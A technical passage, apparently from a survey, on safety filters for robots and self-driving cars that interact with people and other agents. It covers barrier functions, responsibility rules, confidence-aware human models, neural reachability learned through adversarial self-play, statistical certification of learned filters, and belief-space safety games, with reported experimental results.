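The margin may shrink no faster than α times its current value. With α = 0.5 per second, a margin of 1.2 m allows a closing speed of up to 0.6 m/s, and a margin of 0.2 m allows only 0.1 m/s. For many robots, the constraint is linear in the robot's action. The computer can then find the acceptable action closest to the planned one by solving a small quadratic program, a standard problem that takes very little time. If the robot controls its acceleration instead of its speed, the constraint also has to cover how the closing speed changes.

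A group of N agents has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 agents need 190 constraints, and each agent appears in 19 of them. The number of constraints grows far more slowly than the size of a joint grid, but the constraints can conflict. Suppose a robot is in a narrow corridor with one person 2 m in front and another 2 m behind, both walking towards it at 1 m/s, and it must stay at least 0.8 m from each. Both margins are 1.2 m, so with α = 0.5 each gap may close at no more than 0.6 m/s. The robot would have to back away from the person in front at 0.4 m/s or faster while also moving forwards at 0.4 m/s or faster to satisfy the constraint for the person behind, so the quadratic program has no solution. Raising α to 1 lets the robot stand still for now, but the same conflict appears when the margins fall below 1 m.

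A single constraint can also be impossible to meet. Choi and colleagues note that one common way of building barrier functions ignores the limits on the robot's controls, so the filter might require harder braking than the brakes can deliver.

Robots that run compatible software can divide the work. In *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (2026), each pair of robots splits the constraint between them. If the pair may close at 0.6 m/s, an even split lets each robot move towards the other at 0.3 m/s without knowing what the other is about to do. *Combinatorial Safety-Critical Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems via Mixed-Integer Responsibility Allocation* (2026) describes a method that assigns every constraint to at least one robot, so that the two robots in a pair don't both have to make the full correction. Finding the best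 assignment is often too slow in a dense group, so the method solves a simpler, approximate problem.

*Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters* (2026) addresses whether all the constraints can be met at once, including those that involve three or more robots. Responsibility can't be shared this way with pedestrians, because they haven't agreed to take any. The robot has to meet the constraints that involve them by itself, under some assumption about how they will move.

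### Planning in a fixed order

Robots that can communicate can avoid solving the game by planning in turn. The first robot plans as if it were alone and sends its path to the others. The second treats the first as an obstacle moving along that path, plans around it and sends its own path, and so on. Each robot solves one problem with a single decision-maker, so the number of planning problems equals the number of robots.

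Robots later in the order wait longer to plan. If each plan takes 50 ms and each message 10 ms, the tenth robot can't start planning until 540 ms after the first. It will also probably have the longest journey, because none of the earlier robots made room for it. An early robot may plan to stop in a doorway that a later one needs. The later robot then finds no path, although a different order would have worked for both. Ten robots can plan in 3,628,800 different orders, so the computer can't try them all.

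Every robot also has to follow the path it sent. If the first robot brakes for a child, all the later plans may be unsafe, so each robot still needs a fallback policy.

People don't send the robot their plans, so a robot that puts a person first in the order has to guess their path. This is the predict-then-plan design that can lead to freezing. If the robot puts the person last, it plans as though they will always get out of the way. A Stackelberg leader also plans first, but it predicts how the follower will respond.

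### Traffic duties as limits on responses

The remaining methods still model the other agents but allow them fewer responses. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed in 2017, limits responses according to road users' duties to one another. For example, a driver has a duty not to hit the car in front, so the robot can assume that the car behind it will keep a safe distance.

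For a robot travelling at speed v behind a car travelling at speed w, RSS sets the minimum gap at

vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

or at zero if this is negative. Here ρ is the robot's reaction time, a is the most it might accelerate during that time, b is the braking it can be relied on to use afterwards, and B is the hardest braking it expects from the car in front. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, ρ is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s² and b is 5 m/s². If B is 10 m/s², the limit that German regulation lets developers assume, the robot needs a gap of about 34 m. If B is 5 m/s², it needs only 14 m.

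The computer can evaluate this formula almost instantly for every neighbour. The formula also removes the contradiction in the three-car example, because the robot no longer has to guard against a rear driver who deliberately closes the gap. Bahati and colleagues restored a safe set in much the same way, by assuming that the rear driver followed the Intelligent Driver Model and could choose only the reaction time. That model suits this task better than it suits a merge, because the rear driver only has to respond to a car in the same lane.

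If everyone fulfils their duties, no collisions should occur. If somebody doesn't, the robot may still be in a crash, even if RSS can be used to establish that it wasn't to blame. The rules require the robot to avoid a crash that someone else is causing if it can do so without causing another, but this may not be possible. The rules also fit drivers better than children, who may run out from between stopped vehicles regardless of their duties. Hsu and colleagues treat assumptions about nearby agents as part of a robot's operational design domain, the conditions in which its designers expect it to work safely. A developer who relies on duties therefore needs evidence that road users usually fulfil them where the robot operates.

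### Trusting a model of the driver only while it fits

A robot can also start from a model of how people drive and stop relying on it when a particular driver doesn't fit. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, keep the worst-case game but remove responses that a Stackelberg model considers very unlikely. Their safety monitor repeats these steps:

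1. Compare the driver's recent movements with six hypotheses, in which the driver is either leading or following and has a low, medium or high β (the measure of how consistently somebody chooses low-cost actions).
2. Update the probability of each hypothesis.
3. Predict the driver's possible paths over the next two seconds, and discard those with a probability below 0.001.
4. Find the highest and lowest acceleration and turn rate in the remaining paths.
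5. Look up the worst-case safety table for those limits.

If the driver behaves as the model predicts, the limits tighten and the robot has more freedom. If not, the probability shifts towards a low β, which makes almost any path plausible, and the limits widen towards the full worst case. The researchers computed a collection of tables in advance, which makes the lookup fast but uses more memory. At the earlier estimate of 115 MB per table, 100 tables for one other car would take about 11.5 GB.

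They tested the monitor in simulation with three types of driver, 20 times each on a roundabout and on a motorway. The table shows the percentage of time steps in which the safety controller overrode the planner.

| Simulated driver | Roundabout, full worst case | Roundabout, adaptive limits | Motorway, full worst case | Motorway, adaptive limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model | 23.3% | 4.7% | 28.3% | 9.2% |
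| Follows it imperfectly | 29.8% | 7.3% | 43.2% | 17.4% |
| Ignores the robot | 42.1% | 41.7% | 64.8% | 62.3% |

No collisions occurred with either method. When Tian and colleagues removed the confidence estimate, so that the robot always relied on its model, 25% of the roundabout runs ended in a collision when the driver ignored the robot. When they kept the confidence estimate but used a model in which drivers don't react to the robot, the safety controller intervened in 24.7% of steps even with a cooperative driver, about as often as with the full worst case. The method therefore needs both a model of how drivers react and a way to detect when that model is wrong.

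In a replay of 200 recorded encounters between human drivers, the adaptive limits classed fewer as unsafe than the full worst case did, but they still rejected some of the ways people actually drove.

The main weakness is that a driver may change behaviour partway through. The safety filter described at the start works because each check guarantees a working fallback at the next step, but that guarantee depends on the set of possible responses, D, not growing. Suppose the robot begins to merge because the other driver seems to be yielding, and the driver then looks down at a phone. The robot can detect this and restore the full D, but by then it may be in a state that is unsafe against those responses. In the merge example, if the other driver accelerates from the start and the robot takes two seconds to lose confidence in its model, the gap is down to 7 m and shrinking at 4 m/s, which leaves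 the robot 1.75 seconds to get out of the way. The simulated drivers each belonged to one type, so the tests provide little evidence about this case.

### Predictions that depend on the robot's plan

*Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) also limits the opponent to likely responses, but uses a neural network to predict them from the robot's planned movements. The robot can then use its influence on people. In the paper's simulated task, a robot arm and a human arm each reach for one of two mugs or two bottles. If the robot goes for a bottle, the person tends to choose a mug, which leaves the robot a clear path.

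The robot has to reach an object as well as avoid a collision, so the researchers use a reach-avoid game. With the same signs as in the Isaacs equation above, its value is

V(x) = min{ g(x), max{ l(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) } }

Here l(x) is positive when the robot has reached its goal. V is positive only if the robot can get there without entering the failure set on the way. In an ordinary safety game, by contrast, a robot that never moves towards the table may score well.

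The opponent can choose only actions that are likely according to the prediction network. Along each control dimension, the full range of human actions has a width of 20. A predictor that didn't account for the robot's plan reduced this to about 12.5 on average, and one that did reduced it to about 8. When the person was changing their mind, the predictors reduced it only to about 13.7 and 12.8, respectively. Most of the benefit therefore came during ordinary movement, when the person was easier to predict.

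The state also includes the robot's beliefs about the person, which lets the robot plan for how the limits might change as it learns more. The state then has 39 dimensions, far too many for a grid, so the researchers trained neural networks to approximate the solution. They ran 1,000 simulated trials of each method in the table.

| Responses the game allowed for | Collisions | Reached an object | Mean time | Training time |
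|---|---|---|---|---|
| All possible actions | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s | 5 hours |
| Likely actions, ignoring the robot's plan | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s | 28 hours |
| Likely actions, given the robot's plan | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s | 61 hours |

The robot finished about a quarter sooner when its forecast included its influence on the person. The differences in collision rates are small enough to be due to chance. Even the robot that planned for every possible action collided in 1.4% of trials, so none of these learned policies provides a worst-case guarantee.

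Pandya and colleagues then changed how the simulated person behaved. With a stubborn person who never switched objects, the collision rate was 1.8%, almost the same as before. With a person who always went for whatever the robot seemed to want, it doubled to 3.8%. The stubborn person had little effect on collisions because the game already covered several likely goals. Competing with the robot, however, was the opposite of the behaviour the network had learned. The researchers suggest switching to the fully worst-case policy when predictions start to fail. This would have the same problem as Tian and colleagues' method if the switch came too late.

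### Switching to a detailed model when it matters

For most of a drive, nobody's response makes much difference, so a robot can reserve its most detailed model for the exceptions. Qi, Aori and colleagues (2025), in *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving*, trained a small neural network to choose among three planners. The simplest makes one fixed plan against worst-case behaviour. The second uses a scenario tree in which the other driver reacts to the robot. The third also predicts what the robot will learn about the driver at each branch, so it may briefly accelerate to see whether the driver yields.

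To train the network, the researchers ran the planners in more than 10,000 simulated situations and labelled each situation with the simplest planner that did nearly as well as the best. They penalised the network more heavily for choosing too simple a planner than for choosing one more detailed than necessary. The network chose the labelled planner in 94.5% of test cases.

They then simulated 600 merges with one other car, whose driver was cautious in half the runs and aggressive in the other half. None of the planners caused a collision.

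| Planner | Merged in front | Mean computing time per step | Share of steps when switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 1.0% | 0.047 s | 56.3% |
| Tree with reactions | 24.6% | 0.431 s | 42.3% |
| Tree with reactions and learning | 43.0% | 1.148 s | 1.4% |
| Switching between all three | 44.8% | 0.313 s | |

The switching controller merged in front about as often as the most detailed planner, although it used that planner in only 1.4% of steps. At a simulated intersection without traffic lights, it crossed first in 46.2% of runs, compared with 48.5% for the most detailed planner, and cut total computing time by 79%.

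The average time of 0.313 seconds is still six times the simulation's 0.05-second time step. Multiplying each planner's mean time by its share of steps gives only about 0.22 seconds, so the controller probably uses the slower planners in situations where they take longer than usual. Switching also doesn't shorten the slowest steps. When the robot needs the most detailed planner, it has to wait more than a second for an answer, and at 9 m/s it travels about 10 m in that time. These steps tend to come when the two drivers are settling who goes first, so a real car would need a faster implementation or a fallback to follow while it waited.

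The simulated driver was also always one of the two types in the planners' model. A driver of another type could mislead both the detailed planner and the network that decides when to use it, so a separate safety filter would still have to run at every step.

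## Learning the safety value from simulated play

A filter that runs at every step needs a safety value, V, for all the agents together. For a robot and two other cars, a grid of these values would take up 106 terabytes. A neural network can estimate V from the joint state using far less memory. A network with three hidden layers of 512 units has about half a million parameters, which take up 2 MB, and each estimate takes about half a million multiplications. Most of the computation happens during training, which takes hours on a graphics card before the robot starts work, but the estimates contain errors and the designer doesn't know where they are.

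### Fitting a network to the Isaacs equation

Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, trained such a network without any correct values to copy. The true V satisfies the continuous-time Isaacs equation at every state and time, so they trained the network to satisfy it too. They wrote the equation in the form

min{ ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over d of ∇V · f, g(x) − V } = 0

The computer can calculate a network's slopes, so it can work out how far the left side is from zero at any point. Training has four steps:

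1. Fit the network to the end of the horizon, where V equals the present margin g(x).
2. Draw about 65,000 random joint states, with times near the end of the horizon.
3. Adjust the network to bring the left side closer to zero at those points, while keeping the fit at the end.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 100,000 times, gradually including earlier times.

The first step is necessary because wrong functions can also satisfy the equation. For example, if V is −100 everywhere, all its slopes are zero and g(x) − V is positive, so the left side is zero. Starting from the correct values at the end and moving backwards rules out such functions, much as the passes over a grid do.

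The equation contains slopes, so the network has to get the slopes right as well as the values. Many standard networks are made of straight-line pieces, so their slopes jump from one piece to the next. Bansal and Tomlin used sine waves instead, which reduced the error about tenfold.

| Problem | Dimensions | Training time | Cells in a grid with 31 points per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, relative coordinates | 3 | 16 hours | 30,000 |
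| Two vehicles, absolute coordinates | 6 | 17 hours | 890 million |
| Three vehicles | 9 | 20 hours | 2.6 × 10^13 |
| Two cars passing a stranded one | 10 | 25 hours | 8.2 × 10^14 |

The first two rows describe the same pursuit, so V is no more complicated in six dimensions than in three. Bansal and Tomlin argue that training time depends on how complicated V is, and they don't expect networks to avoid exponential growth in general. A grid is far quicker on small problems. Weekly and Bayen's solver took 9 ms for the three-dimensional pursuit.

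In that pursuit, which has a precise solution to compare against, the network misclassified 0.43% of the volume of states. In the three-vehicle game, a pursuer tries to make two other vehicles crash into it or into each other. The network found "leaky corners", states where the pursuer can force the other two to collide even though every pairwise check passes. No grid solution is available to confirm them, and Bansal and Tomlin acknowledge that prediction errors make theoretical guarantees difficult.

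### Training against an adversary

DeepReach requires equations for the dynamics, and it spreads its samples evenly over all possible states, most of which a complicated robot never enters. Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, in *ISAACS* (2023), train on simulated games instead. Their method uses three kinds of network. The safety policy chooses the robot's action u, the adversary chooses the response d, and the critic estimates the smallest margin that will follow. Training repeats these steps:

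1. Simulate games between the safety policy and the adversary, and record every move.
2. Adjust the critic so that its estimate for each state agrees with its estimate for the next one.
3. Adjust the safety policy to raise the critic's estimate, and the adversary to lower it.
4. Play saved versions of both policies against one another, and keep those that win most often.

Without the last step, each policy might learn to beat only its latest opponent.

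For the second step, they use a discounted version of the Isaacs equation:

V(x) = (1 − γ)g(x) + γ min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) }

Here γ is slightly less than 1. *MAGICS* (2024), which develops this kind of training further, notes that discounting by γ is equivalent to giving the game a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step, and that the discounted equation approaches the original as γ approaches 1.

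A discount can make the forecast too optimistic. Suppose the margin is 1 m at every step until an unavoidable crash n steps ahead, when it falls to −0.3 m. The discounted value is then 1 − 1.3γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, this is positive whenever the crash is at least 27 steps away, so even a perfectly trained critic would class the state as safe. With γ = 0.999, the same error occurs only when the crash is at least 263 steps away.

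Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac tested the method on a car described by five numbers, few enough for a grid solution. The learned policies rarely failed when used directly in a filter. A more careful version predicted a path for the fallback and checked a region around it that covered every disturbance in the model. This version had no failures, but it overrode the planner about five times as often as a filter based on the grid solution.

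### The gameplay filter

The simplest way to use the trained networks is to reject any action to which the critic gives a low value. Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Gameplay Filters*, found that the critic was often unreliable or too cautious. Their filter instead simulates one game between the two learned policies at each check:

1. Start a simulation from the robot's current state, and apply the planner's proposed action.
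2. For the rest of the game, let the safety policy control the robot while the adversary tries to make it fail.
3. If the robot reaches a stable stance without falling first, pass the proposed action. Otherwise, switch the real robot to the safety policy.

The robot can stay in a stable stance indefinitely, so a win means it can also stay safe after the game ends. When the team shortened the game, the filter intervened more often because the robot had less time to reach the stance, but the robot remained safe in their simulations. A version that only required the robot not to fall during the game allowed more falls as the game became shorter.

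Each game lasts up to 300 steps, or three seconds, and the computer simulates only one sequence of moves. The filter ran about 3.5 times a second on a single core of a laptop processor, and most of the delay came from the wireless link to the robot.

One game can replace all the others only if the adversary chooses the worst response for the robot. Every other response leaves the robot at least as well off, so a robot that wins this game would win them all. This reasoning fails with a weaker adversary. In the earlier delivery-robot example, the pedestrian can block the robot if it immediately swerves 2 m to the right. But if the learned pedestrian stands still, the two pass 2 m apart in the simulation and the filter approves the swerve.

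If the robot loses the simulated game, the adversary has found a response within the model that defeats the safety policy after the proposed action. A win is less informative because there may still be such a response that the adversary never learned.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the filter on two four-legged robots, using all 36 numbers that describe each robot's motion. The adversary represented pushes of up to 50 newtons on the robot's body, so these experiments don't test responses by other agents. People pulled the first robot with a rope while it walked over flat ground. It also walked over uneven ground, which was not part of its safety training.

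| First robot | Runs without a fall, rope | Tugs withstood | Runs without a fall, uneven ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gameplay filter | 7 of 10 | 53 of 56 | 10 of 10 |
| Filter using only the critic | 4 of 10 | 22 of 28 | 5 of 10 |
| No filter | 0 of 10 | 6 of 16 | 5 of 10 |

With the gameplay filter, the weakest tug that brought the robot down peaked at 52.7 newtons, just above the limit used in training. The filter also slowed the robot on uneven ground, where successful runs took 41 seconds on average, compared with 16 seconds without a filter. On the second robot, the gameplay filter prevented falls in eight of ten rope runs and the manufacturer's walking controller did so in seven, a difference too small to matter. The researchers caution that nobody can repeat exactly the same tugs by hand.

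They then looked for the filter's weaknesses in simulation by training new adversaries, each to defeat one controller, and ran 1,000 games for each pairing. The robot with the gameplay filter stayed safe in 84% of games with random pushes. That rate fell to between 35% and 45% against adversaries trained to defeat other controllers, and to 3% against the one trained to defeat the gameplay filter. The adversary inside the filter was therefore probably far from the worst possible one.

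Even an adversary trained against a specific filter can fail to find the worst response. With the critic-based filter, the robot stayed safe in 44% of games against the adversary trained to defeat that filter. It stayed safe in only 10% against the adversary trained to defeat the gameplay filter, even though that adversary had never practised against the critic-based filter.

*MAGICS* proves that its training converges to a local equilibrium, so the adversary might still do more damage with a very different strategy. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that their filter shouldn't be solely responsible for safety where a failure would be unacceptable.

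### Building a filter into each robot's policy

Even a fast filter can become a bottleneck in a team of robots because it has to correct all their actions together. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) start with a joint filter made of the barrier constraints described earlier. It took 0.3 ms per step for three agents and 16.9 ms for twenty, a third of the robots' 50 ms control period. These times exclude collecting every robot's state. They used this filter to train a policy that each robot can run alone, using only what it senses nearby.

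Simply training with the filter and then removing it doesn't work. If a policy proposes driving into a neighbour, the filter corrects the action and the robot goes on to reach its goal. The learning algorithm may then credit the bad proposal with the good result. A robot trained this way with a standard algorithm collided in 98% of episodes without the filter.

Gadipudi and colleagues made two changes. First, their policy learns from the actions the robots actually carried out after the filter's corrections. Second, they generate artificial states in which robots are about to collide, calculate what the filter would do in each, and train the policy to copy it. They add these states because the filter keeps the robots out of them during training, so the recorded data contain few examples.

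| Training method | Collisions, 3 agents | Collisions, 16 agents | Goals reached, 16 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected actions only | 8% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Copying the filter in artificial states only | 0% | 2% | 92.6% |
| Both | 0% | 7% | 99.6% |

The policies in the table were trained with three agents and ran without a filter. Copying the filter prevented most collisions, while learning from rewards helped more robots reach their goals but was somewhat less safe.

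The finished policy takes 0.6 ms per agent at every team size, so it is slower than the joint filter for three agents and much faster for twenty. In random layouts with two obstacles, policies trained with three agents had no collisions in teams of up to eight. Collisions occurred in less than 1% of episodes for teams of up to sixteen and in 3.3% for teams of twenty. Up to five small drones also flew together without a filter, and in 17 of 18 flights every drone reached its goal without contact.

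Copying errors need not build up over time. The filter requires the margin h to change at a rate of at least −αh. If the policy breaks this limit by at most ν, the rate is at least −αh − ν, and this lower bound is zero when h = −ν/α. A margin that starts non-negative therefore never falls below −ν/α. With α = 0.5 per second and ν = 0.05 m/s, the robot comes at most 10 cm closer than the required distance, so an extra 15 cm of room prevents a collision.

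That argument applies to robots that control their speed directly. For robots that control their acceleration, including the drones, errors from the finite time step can use up most of the margin, so the researchers rely on tests. Their bound on the collision probability also holds only if the artificial states cover the states the robots later meet. All the robots run the same policy, so the results give little evidence of how one of them would cope with pedestrians.

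### Policies that opponents find hard to exploit

A robot can avoid accidents and still be easy to take advantage of. If a car always yields, other drivers can cut in whenever they like. In game theory, a policy's exploitability is the difference between the best result a player can guarantee and the result the policy gets against an opponent who knows its weaknesses. In rock-paper-scissors, this difference is largest for a player who always plays rock and zero for one who chooses at random.

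In *Turning Safety into Competence* (September 2026), Wu, Yang and colleagues train competitive robots in two stages. They first train a safety filter against an adversary, using the method from *MAGICS*. They then train the players' policies against one another with the filter switched on, and keep the same filter when the robots compete.

They prove that a perfect filter does not reduce performance in this setting. The filter changes only unsafe actions, so a player can still make any improvement that safe actions allow. An equilibrium of the filtered game is therefore also an equilibrium of the original game when both players commit to safe behaviour. The proof doesn't cover learned filters, which make mistakes, or reckless opponents.

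In simulation, two four-legged robots raced to cross each other's line on a small field. A robot lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. The researchers compared their method with policies trained for safety in four other ways, both without the filter and with it added at the end.

| Training method | Games won | Games without a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| Filter during training and play | 76.5% | 90.0% |
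| Game ends at a violation, no filter | 56.0% | 84.2% |
| Game ends at a violation, filter added afterwards | 51.3% | 87.6% |
| Penalty for violations, no filter | 52.8% | 75.9% |
| Penalty for violations, filter added afterwards | 53.5% | 89.2% |

Adding the filter after training made every method safer but never changed its win rate by more than 7.4 percentage points. These policies kept proposing actions that the filter had to override. Gadipudi and colleagues found the reverse mismatch when they removed a filter that the policy had trained with.

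Wu and colleagues estimated each method's exploitability from its results against the tournament opponent that did best against it. Against their own method, that opponent's wins exceeded its losses by 11% of games, compared with 54% to 75% for the other methods. An opponent trained specifically to beat their policy might do better, as happened with the gameplay filter.

They also tested a real robot against a person for ten rounds in each role. The robot reached the line in seven rounds as attacker and held the person off until time ran out in seven as defender. It broke a safety rule in two rounds as attacker and one as defender. That is a good result for a competitive game, but the learned filter was far from perfect.

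### What simulated runs can certify

Neural safety filters don't come with any guarantee of their own, as Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, notes before extending a statistical test to filters that track beliefs. The basic test comes from Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*. It treats the trained policy as a black box and estimates how often it fails:

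1. Draw N start states at random from those that the network classes as safe.
2. Simulate the policy from each one until the end of the horizon.
3. Count the runs, k, that enter the failure set.

Suppose the true failure rate is p. If the runs are independent, the probability of exactly i failures is C(N, i) pⁱ(1 − p)^(N−i), where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose which i runs fail. Adding these terms from i = 0 to k gives the probability of k or fewer failures, which gets smaller as p rises. So if p is greater than some limit ε, the probability of seeing so few failures is at most

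Σ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)^(N−i), summed from i = 0 to k

If this sum is at most a small number β, the engineer can state with confidence 1 − β that the failure rate is at most ε.

With no failures, only the first term remains, and the condition is

(1 − ε)^N ≤ β, or N ≥ ln(1/β) / −ln(1 − ε)

For ε = 0.01 and β = 10^-5, this gives 11.513/0.01005 = 1,145.5, so the engineer needs 1,146 runs without a failure to certify a failure rate below 1%. If one run fails, they need 1,418 runs in total. The sampling bound for optimisation required about ten times as many samples because the computer used them to choose the plan, whereas here the policy is finished before the test begins.

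The number of runs needed depends heavily on the failure rate being certified, but not on the number of agents or dimensions, although each run takes longer to simulate with more agents. A limit of 1% would allow a car with 100 encounters a day to fail about once a day, and certifying a limit of one failure in a million takes about 11.5 million runs without a failure.

The same formula applies to the experiments above. Ten safe runs out of ten on uneven ground rule out only failure rates above 26%, at 95% confidence. Gadipudi and colleagues report no collisions in 1,800 episodes with the numbers of agents and obstacles used in training, so the average collision rate across those settings is below 0.64%, with confidence 1 − 10^-5.

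Lin and Bansal applied the test to a DeepReach network for three vehicles. In one case they found 731 failures in 3,684,118 runs, which certifies with 90% confidence that at least 99.979% of the states classed as safe are safe. A designer can accept a lower certified level to get a larger safe set by changing the value of V that counts as safe. Lowering the level from 99.999% to 99.974% enlarged the safe set from 56% to 81% of the states considered. Trying 100 thresholds on the same data and keeping the best can raise the risk of a false certificate to up to 100 times β, so Lin and Bansal set β to 10^-16 for most of their results.

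The certified rate is an average over the start states in the test. Suppose one start state in a thousand has a child close in front of the car, and the policy fails in all of them. The failure rate is then 0.1%, and a test of 1,146 runs has about a one in three chance of including no such state. Even a correct certificate gives little assurance of safety on a road outside a school, where those states are much more common.

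The certificate also applies only to the opponent in the simulation. Lin and Bansal's three vehicles all tried to avoid a collision, and the researchers left worst-case disturbances to future work. An engineer can simulate a learned adversary instead, but the certificate then covers only that adversary. The gameplay filter failed in 16% of games with random pushes and in 97% of games against an adversary trained to defeat it, so an engineer could not have predicted the higher failure rate from a certificate based on random pushes.

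## Unknown intentions as extra dimensions

Most worst-case forecasts assume that the robot's uncertainty stays the same until the end of the forecast. If a car can't yet tell whether somebody ahead is on foot or riding a Segway, the forecast allows for a Segway's speed at every future step, even though another second of watching might show which it is. The car then slows down for a danger it could have ruled out before it had to act.

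A forecast can also be too optimistic if it holds the robot's uncertainty constant. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that believes a driver will stay in their lane, and so computes its safety as if the driver will always want to stay there. Tian and colleagues' confidence-aware monitor updates its limits at every step, but each forecast still treats the latest limits as permanent.

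A forecast can avoid both errors by predicting what the robot will learn. This requires adding the robot's belief about the other agents' intentions to the state.

### How long learning takes

Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, treated the robot's learning rule as a dynamical system whose state includes the robot's belief and whose input is the person's movements. This let them use reachability to calculate the longest time a person could keep the robot from becoming 90% sure of the person's goal while still eventually reaching it.

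They used this worst-case time as the branching time in a contingency plan. In their simulation, a robot car turns left at an intersection while an oncoming driver either goes straight or also turns left. The table gives averages over different starting positions and both of the oncoming driver's goals. A negative closest distance means the cars overlapped.

| Plan | Robot's initial belief | Distance from goal | Closest distance |
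|---|---|---|---|
| Guards against both goals throughout | Not used | 6.88 m | 0.73 m |
| Branches after 0.33 s | Correct | 5.13 m | 0.19 m |
| Branches after 0.33 s | Even odds | 6.10 m | −0.76 m |
| Branches after 0.33 s | Wrong | 5.13 m | −1.55 m |
| Branches at the worst-case learning time | Correct | 2.33 m | 0.58 m |
| Branches at the worst-case learning time | Even odds | 3.42 m | 0.55 m |
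| Branches at the worst-case learning time | Wrong | 5.25 m | 0.54 m |

Waiting for the worst-case time kept the cars apart on average and let the robot make more progress than guarding against both goals did. However, the closest distances varied by nearly a metre between runs, so some runs probably ended in contact.

### Adding beliefs to the state

Bajcsy and colleagues' analysis covers what a robot can learn by watching. *Deception Game* also includes the robot's own actions, which can push other agents into revealing their intentions. If b is the robot's belief, the combined state is z = (x, b), and it changes according to two rules:

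x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), d(t))

b(t+1) = L(b(t), y(t))

Here y is what the robot observes of the other agent, and L is the learning rule, such as Bayes' rule. The other agent's action d therefore changes both the physical state and the robot's belief.

Each possible type of agent, θ, has its own set of responses, D_θ. The forecast allows for the responses of every type whose probability is at least a threshold ε:

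D(z) = all responses in D_θ, for every θ with b(θ) ≥ ε

The Isaacs equation keeps its earlier form, except that the set of responses now depends on the belief:

V(z) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d in D(z) of V(F(z, u, d)) }

where F applies both rules above. When a type's probability falls below ε, the forecast sets that type's responses aside, but they return if the probability rises again. V already accounts for this possibility, so the forecast avoids states where the limits could widen too late for the robot to escape, if the learning rule works as modelled. Setting ε to zero gives the ordinary worst-case game against all types.

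The benchmark in *Deception Game* has a car and a person crossing the road. Five numbers describe the car and two give the person's position, which makes seven physical dimensions. The robot also assigns probabilities to two classes (pedestrian or Segway rider) and nine possible goals along the edge of the road. These 11 probabilities bring the total to 18 dimensions.

Each set of probabilities adds up to one, so 16 numbers would be enough. With 31 points per dimension, a grid over the physical state alone would have 2.8 × 10^10 cells, and a grid over all 16 numbers would have 7 × 10^23. Tracking a second person in the same way would add 13 dimensions, two for position and 11 for beliefs. The researchers therefore approximated V with neural networks, using the adversarial training described in the previous section.

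### One belief update

Along one axis, a pedestrian in the benchmark can move at −2 to 2 m/s and a Segway rider at −8 to 0 m/s, where the sign gives the direction. The threshold for the two classes is 0.2.

Suppose the robot starts with even odds that an agent is a pedestrian rather than a rider, and each observation is four times as likely for a pedestrian. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by four after each observation, from 1:1 to 4:1 and then 16:1.

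| Observations so far | Probability of a rider | Speeds the forecast allows for |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | −8 to 2 m/s |
| One | 1/5 | −8 to 2 m/s |
| Two | 1/17 | −2 to 2 m/s |
| Two, then one that is four times likelier for a rider | 1/5 | −8 to 2 m/s |

After one observation, the rider's probability is exactly 0.2, so the forecast still allows for a rider. After two, it is about 0.06, and the forecast no longer includes the faster speeds. The stretch of road the person could reach then shrinks from 16 m to 6.4 m over the 1.6 seconds that the car in the earlier examples needs to stop from 8 m/s. A single contrary observation brings the faster speeds back into the forecast.

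### Results against an adversary

Hu reports 1,000 simulated trials of this benchmark against a trained adversary. With the belief-space filter, the robot stayed safe in 94.3% of trials and completed its task in 99.8%. With a filter trained the same way but without beliefs, the figures were 77.7% and 37.6%.

The completion rates appear to count only time-outs as failures, so a run with a collision can still count as completed. Hu and colleagues published matching failure rates in 2023 that count both time-outs and collisions. By that count, the robot finished safely in 94.1% of trials with beliefs and 15.4% without.

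Surprisingly, the filter without beliefs was less safe, even though it guards against more responses. With exact solutions, guarding against more responses can't make the robot less safe from a state where it has a winning strategy. The difference may come from training errors, or from starting states where no strategy is safe against every response. A slower robot also spends more time near the adversary.

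Results from a smaller version of the benchmark, which has only five dimensions and so could be solved on a grid by Hu and colleagues, support this explanation. In 1,000 trials, the robot never failed with or without beliefs when the person behaved as the model assumed. It took 4.73 seconds on average with beliefs and 6.27 seconds without. A robot that planned only for the most likely type took 4.49 seconds but failed in 11% of trials. The main benefit of including beliefs is therefore speed, and the safety gap in the larger benchmark probably reflects how hard it is to train the filter without beliefs.

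### How an opponent exploits the robot's beliefs

The belief-space guarantee depends on a condition that Hu and colleagues call the inference hypothesis. At every step, the other agent's next action must be possible for at least one type that the robot gives a probability of ε or more. In the example above, the condition fails if someone moves at −8 m/s while the robot considers a rider less than 20% likely.

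An adversary that obeys this condition benefits from keeping the robot uncertain, because it loses some of its options whenever the robot rules out a type. The learning rule in the benchmark compares the person's speed with the average for each type, 0 m/s for a pedestrian and −4 m/s for a rider. A speed of −2 m/s is equally far from both averages, so if the spread around each is the same, observing that speed leaves the odds unchanged however long the robot watches.

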